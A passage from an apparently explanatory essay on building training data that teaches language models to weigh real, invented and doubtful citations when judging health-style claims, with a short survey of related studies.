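Other sets would use true claims and unsettled ones, so that the model couldn't learn to reject every claim with a citation. The last two rows add cases where the evidence isn't good, which Ma and colleagues' data lacked.

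Keeping the reply about the juice the same is a simplification, because by the earlier arithmetic even a doubtful citation should raise the probability of a claim somewhat. But the increase is seldom large enough to change a phrase like "may lengthen sleep a little", and a model that ignored it would make a much smaller mistake than one that accepted the claim of a cure.

The third and fourth rows need the same reply, so developers would have to label sources by whether the model remembers them, not by whether they exist. If they rewarded the model for calling invented sources fake, it would have to guess from how a name looks, and it would wrongly doubt real researchers with unusual names. Developers would also have to check which sources the model remembers before training it, and repeat the check for the next model, which may remember different ones.

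No published study appears to have trained a model on sets like these. Khurana and colleagues combined true and false claims with real and invented citations on a large scale, but only to test models. The closest experiment is probably Ma and colleagues' combined training. It taught models to distinguish evidence from pressure, but not sound sources from unsound ones.
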